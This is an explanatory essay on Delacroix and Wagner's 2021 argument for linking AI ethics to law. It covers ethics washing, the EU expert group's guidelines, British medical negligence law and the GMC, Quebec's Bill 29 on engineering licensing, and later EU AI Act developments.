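# Delacroix and Wagner on how ethics and regulation can support each other in AI governance

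## What did Delacroix and Wagner think had gone wrong with AI ethics?

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should design, use and control artificial intelligence. From about 2016, governments and companies also practised it publicly by publishing lists of principles for AI and setting up boards to advise on them, at a time when hardly any law dealt with AI by name. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (2021), Sylvie Delacroix and Ben Wagner argue that powerful organisations had misused ethics to fend off legal regulation, and that the remedy is to connect ethics to law rather than abandon ethics.

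*Computer Law & Security Review* published Delacroix and Wagner's article online, free to read, on 27 January 2021. Delacroix, a legal scholar, was then at Birmingham Law School and had earlier written about designing computers for morally loaded situations. Wagner worked on technology policy at Delft University of Technology and had previously run a laboratory on privacy and sustainable computing in Vienna. They want to build an "ethics-regulation interface", their name for the institutional arrangements through which ethical standards and law shape each other. Their model is British healthcare, and they test the idea on a Quebec bill that would have brought some software work under engineers' licensing.

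### The rush to principles

The documents they had in mind appeared in quick succession. In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, produced 23 principles for AI. The Montreal Declaration followed in 2018, as did a "common vision" for AI from the G7 governments. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Wagner co-wrote, lists many more. The engineers' association IEEE had involved hundreds of people in writing its guidance on ethical design. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just issued its own principles, and in June 2019 the G20 derived a non-binding set from them. Daly and colleagues asked whether anyone could enforce such statements or build them into working systems.

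Nearly all of this was soft law, meaning guidelines, declarations and codes that carry no legal penalty. Critics soon called the worst of it "ethics washing", the use of ethical language, boards or guidelines to look responsible and so fend off binding rules. The phrase dates back to at least 2016, when the Irish firm Castlebridge used it in the title of an analysis of Facebook's ethics report.

Wagner had made the accusation himself in a short, angry book chapter, *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018). He wrote that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, the soft option for governments unable or unwilling to regulate. One of his examples is a conference panel on which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis,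 which the panelist blamed on the British government.

His other example is the European Commission, which in 2018 announced ethics guidelines for AI "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already binding law, so Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation in digital technology. Nobody can sue over a right that exists only as an ethical commitment. The Commission had hinted at stricter rules later, without saying what would trigger them. Wagner concluded that people would probably have to violate these "potential" rights often and publicly before anyone made them enforceable.

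He did not conclude that ethics was useless. He separated "thin" from "thick" approaches and set six minimum conditions for the thick kind. Anyone drawing up a framework should:

1. involve all relevant stakeholders early and regularly;
2. provide for independent oversight from outside, which need not be public;
3. make decisions transparently, so that others can see the reasons for them;
4. keep a stable list of standards, and be able to justify choosing these values over others;
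5. never let ethics substitute for fundamental or human rights;
6. state how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

These six conditions are sensible for grading a framework that someone else has written, but they don't specify who should write it, and none requires a penalty for breaking it. Delacroix and Wagner address both gaps in the 2021 article, where they argue that professional bodies should develop the standards with the public, within a legal framework and with effective sanctions. They also explain what ethics is for when it no longer substitutes for law, which the chapter did not do.

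### Politics in moral dress

Delacroix and Wagner start with what they call a confusion between ethics and politics, an idea they take from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. (They date her complaint to "almost forty years ago", but the text they cite appeared in 1999.) Mouffe holds that conflict between groups is a permanent part of political life. She thinks liberals fail to grasp this and translate political conflicts into moral terms, so that a fight over power becomes a question of what all decent people can agree on. Delacroix and Wagner add that any such consensus is temporary, reflects who has the most power at the moment, and always excludes someone.

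Delacroix and Wagner argue, roughly, that when an AI company presents values such as fairness as self-evident, there seems to be no need for a vote. The decisions behind those values still have winners and losers (how much data the company may collect, who may inspect its systems, who pays when they fail), but the losers no longer get a chance to object. Delacroix and Wagner write that the purpose of companies' ethics boards and guidelines is political, and that if these prevent or reduce legal regulation, "they will have done their job".

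That is a claim about motive, and the article offers little direct evidence for it. The best-known case it cites is Google, which in 2019 dissolved an AI ethics board little more than a week after setting it up, because staff and the public objected to its membership and purpose. This fits Mouffe's argument rather well, because the company had presented the board as an ethical body and people saw at once that choosing its members was a political act. It is a weaker example of ethics washing, since the board collapsed before it could have held off any rule. Delacroix and Wagner also report that Facebook and Microsoft had publicly asked for more regulation, on matters such as facial recognition and election integrity. They concede that such requests are easy to dismiss, but take them as a sign of a real gap in the law. That reading is reasonable, though it is hard to square with the view that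 corporations only want to escape regulation.

The argument from Mouffe also applies more widely than Delacroix and Wagner need. If every consensus rests on power and excludes someone, then so do statutes and the codes that professional bodies have agreed with the public. Law differs from a company's principles because the losers in a legislature know they have lost and can campaign to reverse the result. The objection to ethics washing is then that it hides the exclusion, and Delacroix and Wagner are persuasive on this narrower point.

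### Declarations nobody has to answer for

Delacroix and Wagner also find that none of the Montreal Declaration, the Asilomar principles, the G7 texts and a 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe creates an institution or clearly assigns responsibility to a particular group or sector. This complaint would hold even if every signatory were sincere. California's legislature passed a measure "expressing support" for the Asilomar principles, but it imposed no duties on anyone.

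Scholars who saw the problem also tended not to say who should act. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka described a path from ethics through technical standards to regulation, and called for strong institutional frameworks along the way. Delacroix and Wagner point out that Winfield and Jirotka never specified which regulatory bodies should be involved. This is the strongest part of the diagnosis, because readers can check whether a declaration names who has to act.

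### Trolley problems and test cars

Ethical debate can also draw attention away from what the rules should be. The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Researchers at MIT turned it into a website, Moral Machine, which asked the public whom a driverless car should spare. Meanwhile, Uber was testing driverless cars on public roads, and in 2018 one killed a woman in Arizona. Delacroix and Wagner would have preferred the public to ask why anyone allowed Uber to put a poorly developed system on the road.

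The contrast is a good one, because a trolley problem assumes a car that detects everybody and only needs instructions on whom to hit, whereas the practical issue was whether the car worked and who had checked. But the article gives no evidence that the puzzle displaced the policy question, which would mean showing that legislators or journalists dropped the subject of road permits because they were occupied with trolley problems. The companion example is weaker still. Delacroix and Wagner say policymakers seemed more worried about artificial general intelligence taking over the world than about machine learning in criminal justice. They assume that the worry about general intelligence is a distraction, and the article they cite for the worry about criminal justice is about Facebook's censorship rules.

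### "Do good" and the Charter

Their longest complaint is about the guidelines that Wagner had criticised before they were written. The Commission had appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to draft them. The group released a first version on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

Delacroix and Wagner object that the draft places fundamental rights under a vaguer notion, "ethical purpose", and then reduces them to five maxims: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, and operate transparently. Human dignity and freedom of expression lose their legal meaning in the process. They expect this loss to spread, because engineers who need to encode a constraint in software will find a short maxim far more convenient than a right and use it instead. Meanwhile, the expert group can claim to have "integrated" fundamental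 rights, and so to have answered the common criticism that such rights are ignored.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contains a good deal that Delacroix and Wagner might have welcomed, more than a reader of the criticism alone would expect. The group called fundamental rights the "bedrock" of its ethical principles, a line Delacroix and Wagner quote. It assumed compliance with those rights and with all applicable regulation, and said the guidelines "in no way" replace that compliance. It also said it did not want to substitute for regulation or deter it. Before presenting its maxims, the group set out five families of rights, from human dignity to the rights of citizens dealing with public authorities.

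Yet less obvious parts of the draft support their suspicion. One page before the word "bedrock", the group wrote that ethics is "the foundation for, as well as a complement to, fundamental rights", which makes rights rest on ethics instead of ethics on rights. The group also took its maxims from AI4People rather than from the Charter. AI4People was a project that had sorted existing lists of AI principles under four headings from a medical ethics textbook and added a fifth. Freedom of expression appears under "Do no Harm", in a list of things that AI systems should not threaten. The group wrote that there was "no set way" to resolve conflicts between principles, whereas courts routinely weigh one right against another and have a body of precedent for doing it. The group kept rights alongside the maxims, contrary to what a quick reading of the charge would suggest, but it connected the two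 so loosely that a hurried engineer could drop the rights and keep the maxims.

The final version partly met the objection. The draft had defined trustworthy AI by two components, ethical purpose and technical robustness, and had included legal compliance in the first. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), has three: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The maxims became four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and "do good" was dropped. Delacroix and Wagner still warn that the final text could allow rights to be reduced to concepts like "do good", which is a harsh criticism given that the phrase had been removed. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now listed the grounding in human rights as a strength of the guidelines, but noted that guidelines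 are always voluntary.

The harshest criticism came from one of the group's 52 members, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the outcome "ethical white-washing". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* recounts that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining uses of AI that Europe should rule out. In March 2019 Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy.

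Delacroix and Wagner cite Metzinger as an ally, and he agrees with them about ethics washing. But he objects to the guidelines because they left out prohibitions and because of who wrote them, while Delacroix and Wagner object to putting rights in an ethics document at all. Even with all his red lines restored, the guidelines would have been voluntary. Metzinger was also less dismissive of them than the slogan "ethics washing" suggests. In the same article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, he called them a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

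### An open question, and two ways to lose it

All these complaints rest on a particular idea of ethics. Delacroix and Wagner follow the philosopher Bernard Williams and define ethics by a question that goes back to Socrates: how should I, or we, live? No formula settles the answer, and people have to keep asking because the "I" and the "we" keep changing. On this view, a list of principles presented as the final answer is no longer ethics.

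Circumstances can limit a person's choices about how to live, whatever her values. Someone whose employer's software sets her shifts a day ahead, for example, has fewer ways to arrange her life. Legal rules can reduce such constraints, but they also impose their own, which somebody has to question in turn. This is why ethics is described as the law's "critical best friend". The expert group held much the same view, and wrote in its draft that no code of ethics can ever replace ethical reasoning. But it had no institution in which that reasoning would continue after the group finished its work.

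Delacroix and Wagner see two possible losses. If ethics washing works, companies will have weakened regulation that people needed. If it fails and legislators disregard the ethics boards, the law could still lose the criticism that ethics provides. This would happen if everyone came to believe that ethics and law compete, so that more of one means less of the other. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti had named this second danger "ethics bashing". It is less obvious than the first, and including it makes the article more than another denunciation of corporate ethics.

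### What the law has filled in since

Some of the legal gaps have since closed, at least in Europe. Delacroix and Wagner wrote that no general legal provision put AI transparency into practice, only limited ones such as articles 13 to 15 of the EU's data protection regulation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, now contains one. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. Those who deploy such systems must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Generative systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine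 at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The new labelling duty covers only part of the gap. A rejected applicant can learn from a label that a machine was involved, but not how it reached its decision, which is closer to what the data protection articles address.

Metzinger's red lines have also returned, this time as law. The Act has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 it has also prohibited systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

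The Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before use, which is the kind of legal duty Wagner found lacking in 2018. But in July 2026 legislators postponed most of the high-risk rules, including this one, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields that National Law Review lists as including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Legislators attributed the burden on companies partly to delays in the technical standards meant to show them how to comply.

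## How would ethics and law divide the work?

Even a detailed statute leaves many decisions to the people who build and run a system. Delacroix and Wagner look to British medicine to work out who should set standards for those decisions. Doctors, judges and Parliament have argued over much the same question there for decades.

### The Bolam test

In an ordinary negligence case, the judge decides how much care a reasonable person would have taken. But under the Bolam test, named after the patient in a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if the judge thinks those doctors are wrong.

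The UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) shows how this works. Neil McCulloch went into a Scottish hospital twice with chest pains, and the same cardiologist saw him both times. One possible diagnosis was pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, which doctors sometimes treat with anti-inflammatory drugs. She neither prescribed nor mentioned the drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital for the second time, and his family sued. An expert witness supported the cardiologist's decision, and the trial judge could not call that evidence unreasonable or illogical. That was enough to clear her on the choice of treatment, however many other specialists would have prescribed the drugs.

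For a long time judges made the test increasingly generous to doctors. Jonathan Montgomery, in *The virtues and vices of professionalism*, a 2010 book chapter, describes how judges declined to choose between rival schools of medical thought and accepted that even a small group of specialists could count as a responsible body. In 1985 Lord Diplock applied the test to everything a doctor does for a patient, including giving advice. Montgomery concludes that doctors who met a basic level of practice were nearly immune from litigation.

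In *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords pulled back a little, holding that a court may reject professional opinion that does not withstand logical scrutiny. Scholars disagree about how much this changed. Montgomery saw little sign that judges had begun to set medical standards themselves. In *Who's In Charge* (2015), Foster and Miola say they think *Bolitho* was effective, because expert witnesses now justify their views at length and defendants are less willing to fight borderline cases, though they admit that this is hard to show from reported judgments.

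### Who decides a moral question?

Charles Foster and José Miola accept the Bolam test for technical skill, but they object when judges leave moral questions to doctors as though they were medical questions.

Their main example comes from two rulings of the early 1990s, in which Lord Donaldson held that a parent could consent to treatment that a child under 18 refused. Critics pointed out that a doctor could then perform an abortion on an unwilling 17-year-old. Donaldson agreed that this was legally possible, but he trusted medical ethics to prevent it. Miola checked the guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC) and the British Medical Association (BMA) and found no specific prohibition in either, but repeated encouragement for doctors to seek legal advice. Since the judge had left the matter to the profession, which had left it to the lawyers, the individual doctor would probably have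 to decide by conscience.

Foster and Miola conclude that law should be the "senior partner", because the more a question concerns ethics, the stronger the case for a court to decide it. Doctors know better than anyone how to perform an abortion, for example, but they have no special competence to decide whether to perform one on somebody who refuses.

Delacroix and Wagner treat this as a typical case of seeing law and ethics as rivals for control. That is only half fair, because Foster and Miola approve of a division of labour in which the law sets a minimum and the GMC demands more, so that a doctor can break professional rules while staying within the law. Delacroix and Wagner also reply that the worry shrinks once professional ethics becomes a collective effort and no longer depends on each doctor's conscience. But the guidance in the abortion example was already collective, since two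 national bodies had written it, and a professional body fills the gap only if it commits itself to an answer.

### What clinical freedom is for

Montgomery had already replied to an earlier version of Miola's complaint. He suggests that judges may have deliberately left room for doctors in order to join law and professional ethics into a single system. He explains the purpose of such a system using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and positive liberty, or freedom to do something. If clinical freedom is negative, doctors may do as they please within certain limits, without further scrutiny. Montgomery prefers the positive reading, in which the law protects doctors' judgement so that they can act on their profession's values for the benefit of their patients.

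This only works if the profession has values worth protecting and outsiders can find out what they are. The sociologist Terence Johnson argued in 1972 that professions use their special knowledge to tell clients what they need and how they will get it. Montgomery takes that criticism seriously, and his best evidence that medicine has changed is the GMC's guidance. Until 1995 its "Blue Book" mostly described misbehaviour for which doctors could lose their registration. The GMC then introduced *Duties of a Doctor*, a series that set out what good medical practice consists of, and it enforces those principles through disciplinary proceedings. Montgomery calls this a fundamental shift, though he accepts that it was partly a defensive response to scandals.

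The change makes a doctor's obligations much easier to check, but that doesn't show that care improved. Foster and Miola open their article with the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where staff routinely neglected patients. The chair of the public inquiry, which reported in 2013, concluded that the whole system had failed to protect them. Good Medical Practice had existed for years by then. Delacroix and Wagner present healthcare as a success and do not discuss this failure.

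They also want the public to help write the standards, but their example is weak. When a hospital detains a psychiatric patient for a long period, a tribunal, which must include lay members, has to decide whether the detention meets the criteria in the Mental Health Act 1983. Montgomery sees this as a "new professionalism", in which the law neither defers to doctors nor overrides them. But the lay members apply Parliament's criteria to one patient at a time and have no part in writing professional standards. Parliament, not the profession, also gave them their seats.

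### Where judges now draw the line

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that the Bolam test does not determine which risks of treatment doctors must disclose to patients. Montgomery, who is unrelated to the scholar of that name, was a diabetic woman of small stature who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic women had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk because she expected Montgomery to ask for a caesarean and thought caesareans were not in women's interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

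The judges held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Doctors can no longer defend withholding this information by showing that their colleagues would have withheld it too.

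McCulloch's family tried to extend this by arguing that a court should also decide which alternatives are reasonable, and that the cardiologist should at least have told him about the drugs. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and explained why with an invented case. Suppose there are ten possible treatments and a doctor, supported by responsible professional opinion, considers only four reasonable. She must tell the patient about those four and their risks, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. She need not mention the other six, even if other responsible doctors would offer them. The judges feared that a wider duty would overwhelm patients with information and push doctors into defensive medicine. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' summary, describes the test for narrowing ten to four as still Bolam "as qualified by Bolitho".

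Delacroix and Wagner wrote that the Bolam test survived "at least for matters other than risk disclosure", and *McCulloch* confirms this. The cases are also a better example of mutual support than the tribunals. In 2008 the GMC told doctors to find out what each patient wanted to know, when, according to Foster and Miola, the law required little more than a list of material risks. The 2015 ruling, which focused on the particular patient, brought the law closer to the professional standard. In *McCulloch* the judges found "strong support" for their view in submissions from the GMC and the BMA.

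But judges decided in both cases which questions belonged to doctors, and in 2015 they wrote that courts, not the medical professions, determine people's rights. That makes the law more like Foster and Miola's senior partner than an equal partner. The line is also less clear than the court suggests. The family's lawyers reasonably argued that a judgement of clinical suitability contains a value judgement that the patient may disagree with. For example, a doctor who rules out a drug because its side effects outweigh the relief has decided for the patient how much each matters.

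### A regulator and a trade union

Delacroix and Wagner are unreliable on the medical institutions they discuss. They name the British Medical Association (BMA) as the professional body that has to spell out doctors' obligations, but support this with the history of guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC). A page later they call the GMC a professional body that mostly represented doctors' views and acquired "regulatory teeth" only recently.

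The BMA is a trade union and professional association that represents doctors. The GMC has been the regulator since 1858. In the days of the Blue Book, it could already punish doctors by removing them from the register, so the change in 1995 was to what it told doctors to do.

The Court of Appeal's *BMA v GMC* (2026) sets out where the General Medical Council (GMC) gets its authority. Under the Medical Act 1983, the GMC keeps the register of doctors, and falsely claiming to be a registered doctor is a crime. The GMC's overriding objective is to protect the public. Section 35 of the Act lets it advise doctors on conduct, performance and medical ethics, and it issued Good Medical Practice under that power.

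The case shows how much the two bodies can disagree. The government had asked the GMC to regulate physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who do some medical work under supervision but are not doctors. The BMA objected to Good Medical Practice calling doctors and both kinds of associate "medical professionals", took the GMC to court, and lost. The GMC had consulted the public on a draft for twelve weeks in 2022, and the BMA's response had not mentioned the phrase.

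So the "professional" half of the medical model already rests on a statute. This weakens the article's argument that computing's professional bodies resemble early medical ones and could gain enforcement powers in the same way, because the body that became today's medical regulator was never a voluntary association.

### Who does what

Delacroix and Wagner never set out their division of labour in one place, but it comes to roughly this:

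- Legislatures and regulators set the limits of professional discretion. On some matters they remove it altogether and give people rights, as data protection law does.
- Courts interpret that legislation, hear claims from people who have suffered harm, and supervise the professional bodies.
- Professional bodies turn general values into specific duties, revise them as technology and needs change, and discipline members who break them.
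- Lay people take part in local forums where professionals and the public work out the standards together.

The professional body would be the first to impose sanctions, which could include expulsion. If professional associations are unwilling to punish anyone, the state has to provide accountability. Delacroix and Wagner find that the codes of the main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, lack clear sanctions of this kind.

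Delacroix and Wagner take their test of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who distinguishes two meanings. As a virtue, accountability is a quality people praise in a responsible person or organisation. As a mechanism, it is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Google's old motto, "don't be evil", depended on virtue. Its chief executive once said that evil was whatever Sergey Brin, one of the founders, said it was, and nobody could question Brin or overrule him. A doctor before the General Medical Council, by contrast, has to answer questions and can lose the right to practise.

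The test is useful because it rules out most corporate ethics boards, but it sets no conditions on who sits in the forum. A panel of the actor's friends could pass. So could a court that takes its standard from the defendant's colleagues, which is roughly what troubled Foster and Miola. The lay members therefore matter a lot, but they are the vaguest part of the proposal. Delacroix and Wagner complain that documents like the EU expert group's guidelines were produced without a sound way of choosing participants, yet they don't describe one for their own forums or say whether the public would have a vote.

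### Two kinds of vulnerability

Better laws would not be enough, partly because of what Delacroix and Wagner call "development-of-self vulnerability", the risk that data profiles hold people to their recorded past and hinder them from redefining who they are. Someone who has given up gambling, for example, may keep seeing betting offers because every system she uses still treats her as a gambler. They compare this vulnerability to the German constitutional right to the free development of one's personality. Data protection law can reduce the risk, they write, but "cannot entirely prevent it", because regulation concentrates on identifiable, sensitive decisions. In the gambling example, no single advert is a decision of that sort.

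For background they cite *Taking Turing by surprise* (2018), where Delacroix argues that habits shape people's sense of self and their idea of a life worth living, and that people revise these when something genuinely surprises them. She fears that if machines take over moral choices, people will drift into long "moral holidays" and lose the ability to question how they live. She would design decision-support software to jolt its users now and then. Her argument helps explain why a profile that shows a person only her own past could do harm, though it is philosophical and not an empirical finding about people who use such systems.

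"Rights vulnerability", a more concrete idea, is the risk that many small decisions inside automated systems cut off people's rights in ways that are hard to remedy. For example, a subcontractor's subcontractor might make a choice in shared code that much later causes someone to lose a payment. Delacroix and Wagner point to failures in Sweden's automated unemployment benefits. They say this kind of harm is hard to put right afterwards, but they do not claim that law cannot prevent it.

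Professional standards could help with both, because they apply to programmers before anyone has grounds to sue. A code might require engineers to let users clear an old profile, or to check how an error in a shared component would affect a benefit claim. Discipline is harder to imagine, since a professional tribunal judges one member for one breach, whereas rights vulnerability arises because fault is spread across many people, none of whom may have done anything very wrong.

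### Who writes the code, and when?

The proposal does not settle whether public bodies should write ethical frameworks. Delacroix and Wagner advise regulators and other public bodies to encourage professional organisations to write them "rather than endeavouring to develop them themselves", and they say the European Commission was the wrong body to write one. But at the end of the same paragraph, they write that such frameworks should come from "professional standards bodies or public sector organisations", provided that effective sanctions exist.

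Perhaps they meant to exclude only remote institutions such as the Commission, since they want national bodies that draw on local debate. But the stricter version would rule out their own model, because the GMC is a statutory regulator and writes the code. The looser version is better, because a code-writing body's duty to consult the people affected and its power to punish breaches matter more than whether it is public or professional.

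Delacroix and Wagner also don't say whether professional standards or law should come first. They write only that their call for professional bodies "both presupposes and reinforces" the call for strong law. Companies would benefit from this ambiguity, because if standards may come first, an industry can cite them as a reason to postpone legislation, a tactic that Delacroix and Wagner set out to stop. But if every detail of the law must come first, practitioners will have little part in shaping it, and Delacroix and Wagner warn that rigid rules from above can disempower the people they were meant to protect.

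Medical history suggests that a statute can first create a regulator and its powers, with detailed standards to follow. Parliament set up a medical regulator with a register long before that regulator wrote a positive code, and judges later strengthened patients' rights.

This route is slow, even with the institution in place. The Court of Appeal recounts that the government began consulting on regulating physician and anaesthesia associates in October 2017, when they had already worked in the health service for years. The GMC produced interim standards for them in 2021 but never put them into effect. Its powers over the two occupations began in December 2024, more than seven years after the consultation opened.

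## Can computing be governed as a profession?

In most countries anyone may write software for a living, so no regulator has the power over programmers that the General Medical Council has over doctors. Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI development is too unlike medicine to copy its methods. He was criticising the lists of AI ethics principles, at least 84 by then, many of which resembled the four principles of medical ethics. Delacroix and Wagner don't cite him, but the differences he describes are a problem for anyone who wants to govern programmers the way doctors are governed.

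### Four differences from medicine

Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. Developers have nobody in the patient's position. When a bank buys software to score loan applicants, for example, the customer is the bank, and the developer's employer answers to its own shareholders. Mittelstadt admits that hospitals have budgets too, but he thinks strict regulation keeps them from putting costs ahead of patients.

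Medicine also has a long record of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has since expanded it into detailed guidance on particular practices. Developers come from many disciplines, may never see the people their work harms, and often build systems that no one person fully understands. It is hard to say what a good developer would have done in a given case. Mittelstadt finds the codes of the two big computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, short and theoretical compared with medicine's.

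The other two differences Mittelstadt identifies are in how each field applies its principles and punishes negligence. Hospital staff follow policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have built up over many cases, and rarely reason from principles such as autonomy. Researchers have devised methods for building values into software, but have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose her licence, whereas he finds little comparable accountability for AI developers outside areas such as data protection.

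Delacroix and Wagner accept that computing differs from medicine, but reply that medical bodies also gained their powers late. That history is shaky, but the reply still counters most of the differences Mittelstadt lists, because people can build up precedents, methods and sanctions over time. Mittelstadt himself says that stronger standards are possible, though he thinks they will be hard to write. However, time will not give a developer of loan software the kind of relationship a doctor has with a patient.

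That difference matters less than it seems, because engineers have no patients and many work for companies with shareholders, yet some places license them. Quebec's engineering regulator, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, told legislators in its brief *Projet de loi n° 29* (2019) that engineers have duties to society as well as to the client, whether they work for a manufacturer, a consultancy or the government. The law can therefore place a public duty on people whose employers have other aims. Engineering is a closer model for computing than medicine is, so Quebec is a better test of the proposal than anything in the GMC's history.

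### Does ethics need a profession, or only a law?

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI ethics with bioethics. They think bioethics succeeded mainly because legislators turned its debates into law and regulated healthcare workers. AI ethics has mostly not been put into practice. Even among government documents, only 18.7 per cent proposed legally binding rules. The researchers want developers to be regulated first, and ask "on whom" anyone could impose standards while programming remains an unregulated occupation.

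They agree with Delacroix and Wagner that ethics needs legal backing, but legislators can simply impose standards on companies, as the EU has done with the providers of AI systems. Anyone arguing for licensing developers therefore has to show what licensing would add to the regulation of their employers.

### What is expulsion worth?

Delacroix and Wagner argue that the computing associations lack clear sanctions. They cite the ACM's code, which asks members to treat violations as "inconsistent with membership". They find it unclear whether the association would exclude anyone, and say its published enforcement procedure gives no further guidance.

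Mittelstadt wrote that both associations can expel members but have no other formal sanctions. An expelled programmer can keep working because her job doesn't require membership. This is a more serious objection than unclear drafting, and it also counts against Delacroix and Wagner, whose example of a meaningful consequence is expulsion. Even a clear expulsion rule would change little unless membership came with a licence to practise.

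Some evidence also suggests that codes do little by themselves. Corrêa and colleagues describe an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave moral dilemmas about software to 63 students and 105 professional developers. The researchers found no evidence that the ACM's code influenced the answers. Answers to invented dilemmas are not the same as behaviour at work, but Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis on professional behaviour which also found that a code reduced unethical conduct only where organisations enforced it and made it part of their culture.

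### What Quebec proposed

In Quebec, a professional order is a regulator that controls entry to an occupation. Each order has disciplinary councils that follow statutory rules, and Delacroix and Wagner present this arrangement as a model for computing. The law can also create reserved activities, which only licensed members may do.

On 5 June 2019 Sonia LeBel, Quebec's justice minister, introduced Bill 29. Much of it dealt with dentistry and architecture. The engineering part updated a 1964 statute that three earlier bills had failed to modernise, and drew heavily on a 2007 report by GERLI, an expert group. Delacroix and Wagner list GERLI and the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (the Order) as "trade associations" that welcomed the bill, but neither is one. The government's professions office set up GERLI to redefine engineering, and the Order regulates engineers. They also confuse the BMA,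 the British doctors' trade union, with the GMC, the doctors' regulator.

Delacroix and Wagner say that "almost any computing system" could have needed a licensed engineer. The Order's clause-by-clause commentary, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Projet de loi 29* (2019), shows something much narrower. The bill dealt with software in two places:

- Section 3 listed the "works", such as bridges and the mechanical systems of buildings, on which only engineers could do certain tasks. One item was an "autonomous" electronic or computer system that runs another listed work, including its software. The Order's examples are lift software, industrial controllers and trackside devices that stop trains.
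- Section 2 gave engineers the sole right to certify, during design, that certain software based on engineering models produced valid results. Anyone could still have written the software or used it.

Delacroix and Wagner conflate the two provisions, and the word "autonomous" may have made the first sound like a rule about AI, but the Order's heading for it is "embedded systems". That provision would not have covered a program that recommends videos or scores loan applicants, because such a program does not run a bridge or a lift.

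They were right that the drafting was loose, though. Even the Order could not tell whether the certification rule covered only design software or every computer system based on engineering models, such as one that calculates air pollution. In its August brief, the Order named AI and cybersecurity among the new risks to the public and asked legislators to extend the rule to the whole field of engineering, which the bill defined to include systems that exchange or transform information. That amendment would have made the worry about scope much more reasonable.

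### Who was for it, and who was against?

The Order supported the bill but asked for thirteen changes. The Montreal chamber of commerce wrote the Order a letter of support. According to Delacroix and Wagner, the main opponent was the Coalition for the Future of Computing, which included Microsoft, the Montreal company Element AI and an association of freelance IT workers. The coalition wanted legislators to drop the licensing requirement and require certification of "critical software" instead.

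Delacroix and Wagner mention this counter-proposal without assessing it, although it raises a basic question about their own. Certifiers examine the product, whoever made it, while licensing bodies examine the person and rely on her to produce a safe product. When hundreds of people build a system, inspecting it may well be easier than deciding which of them need a licence.

Besides objecting to the scope, they criticize the drafters for simply copying the entry requirements for engineers and applying them to computing. The Order had seen part of this problem and asked for power to issue permanent restricted permits to people with unusual backgrounds who were expert in one activity. Such permits could have let in a skilled programmer with no engineering degree. But the official printing of the Act, the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Bill 29* (2021), provides only for temporary permits for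 specific projects.

Their third complaint is that new associations could not join the system. The government appoints one order for an entire field, so it would probably have put the engineers in charge of computing, and a group of freelancers or a local chapter of the ACM would have had no formal role. Delacroix and Wagner want such groups to help write the standards, because otherwise the regulator's power would lack legitimacy. This follows from their general argument, but they don't explain how it would work, including whether each association would have a vote or could discipline its own members. If several bodies could license the same work, programmers might join the most lenient one.

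### Starting with political campaigns

Delacroix and Wagner propose that legislators define a small set of high-risk uses and expand it slowly. They give data-intensive technology for election campaigns as an example of a promising place to start.

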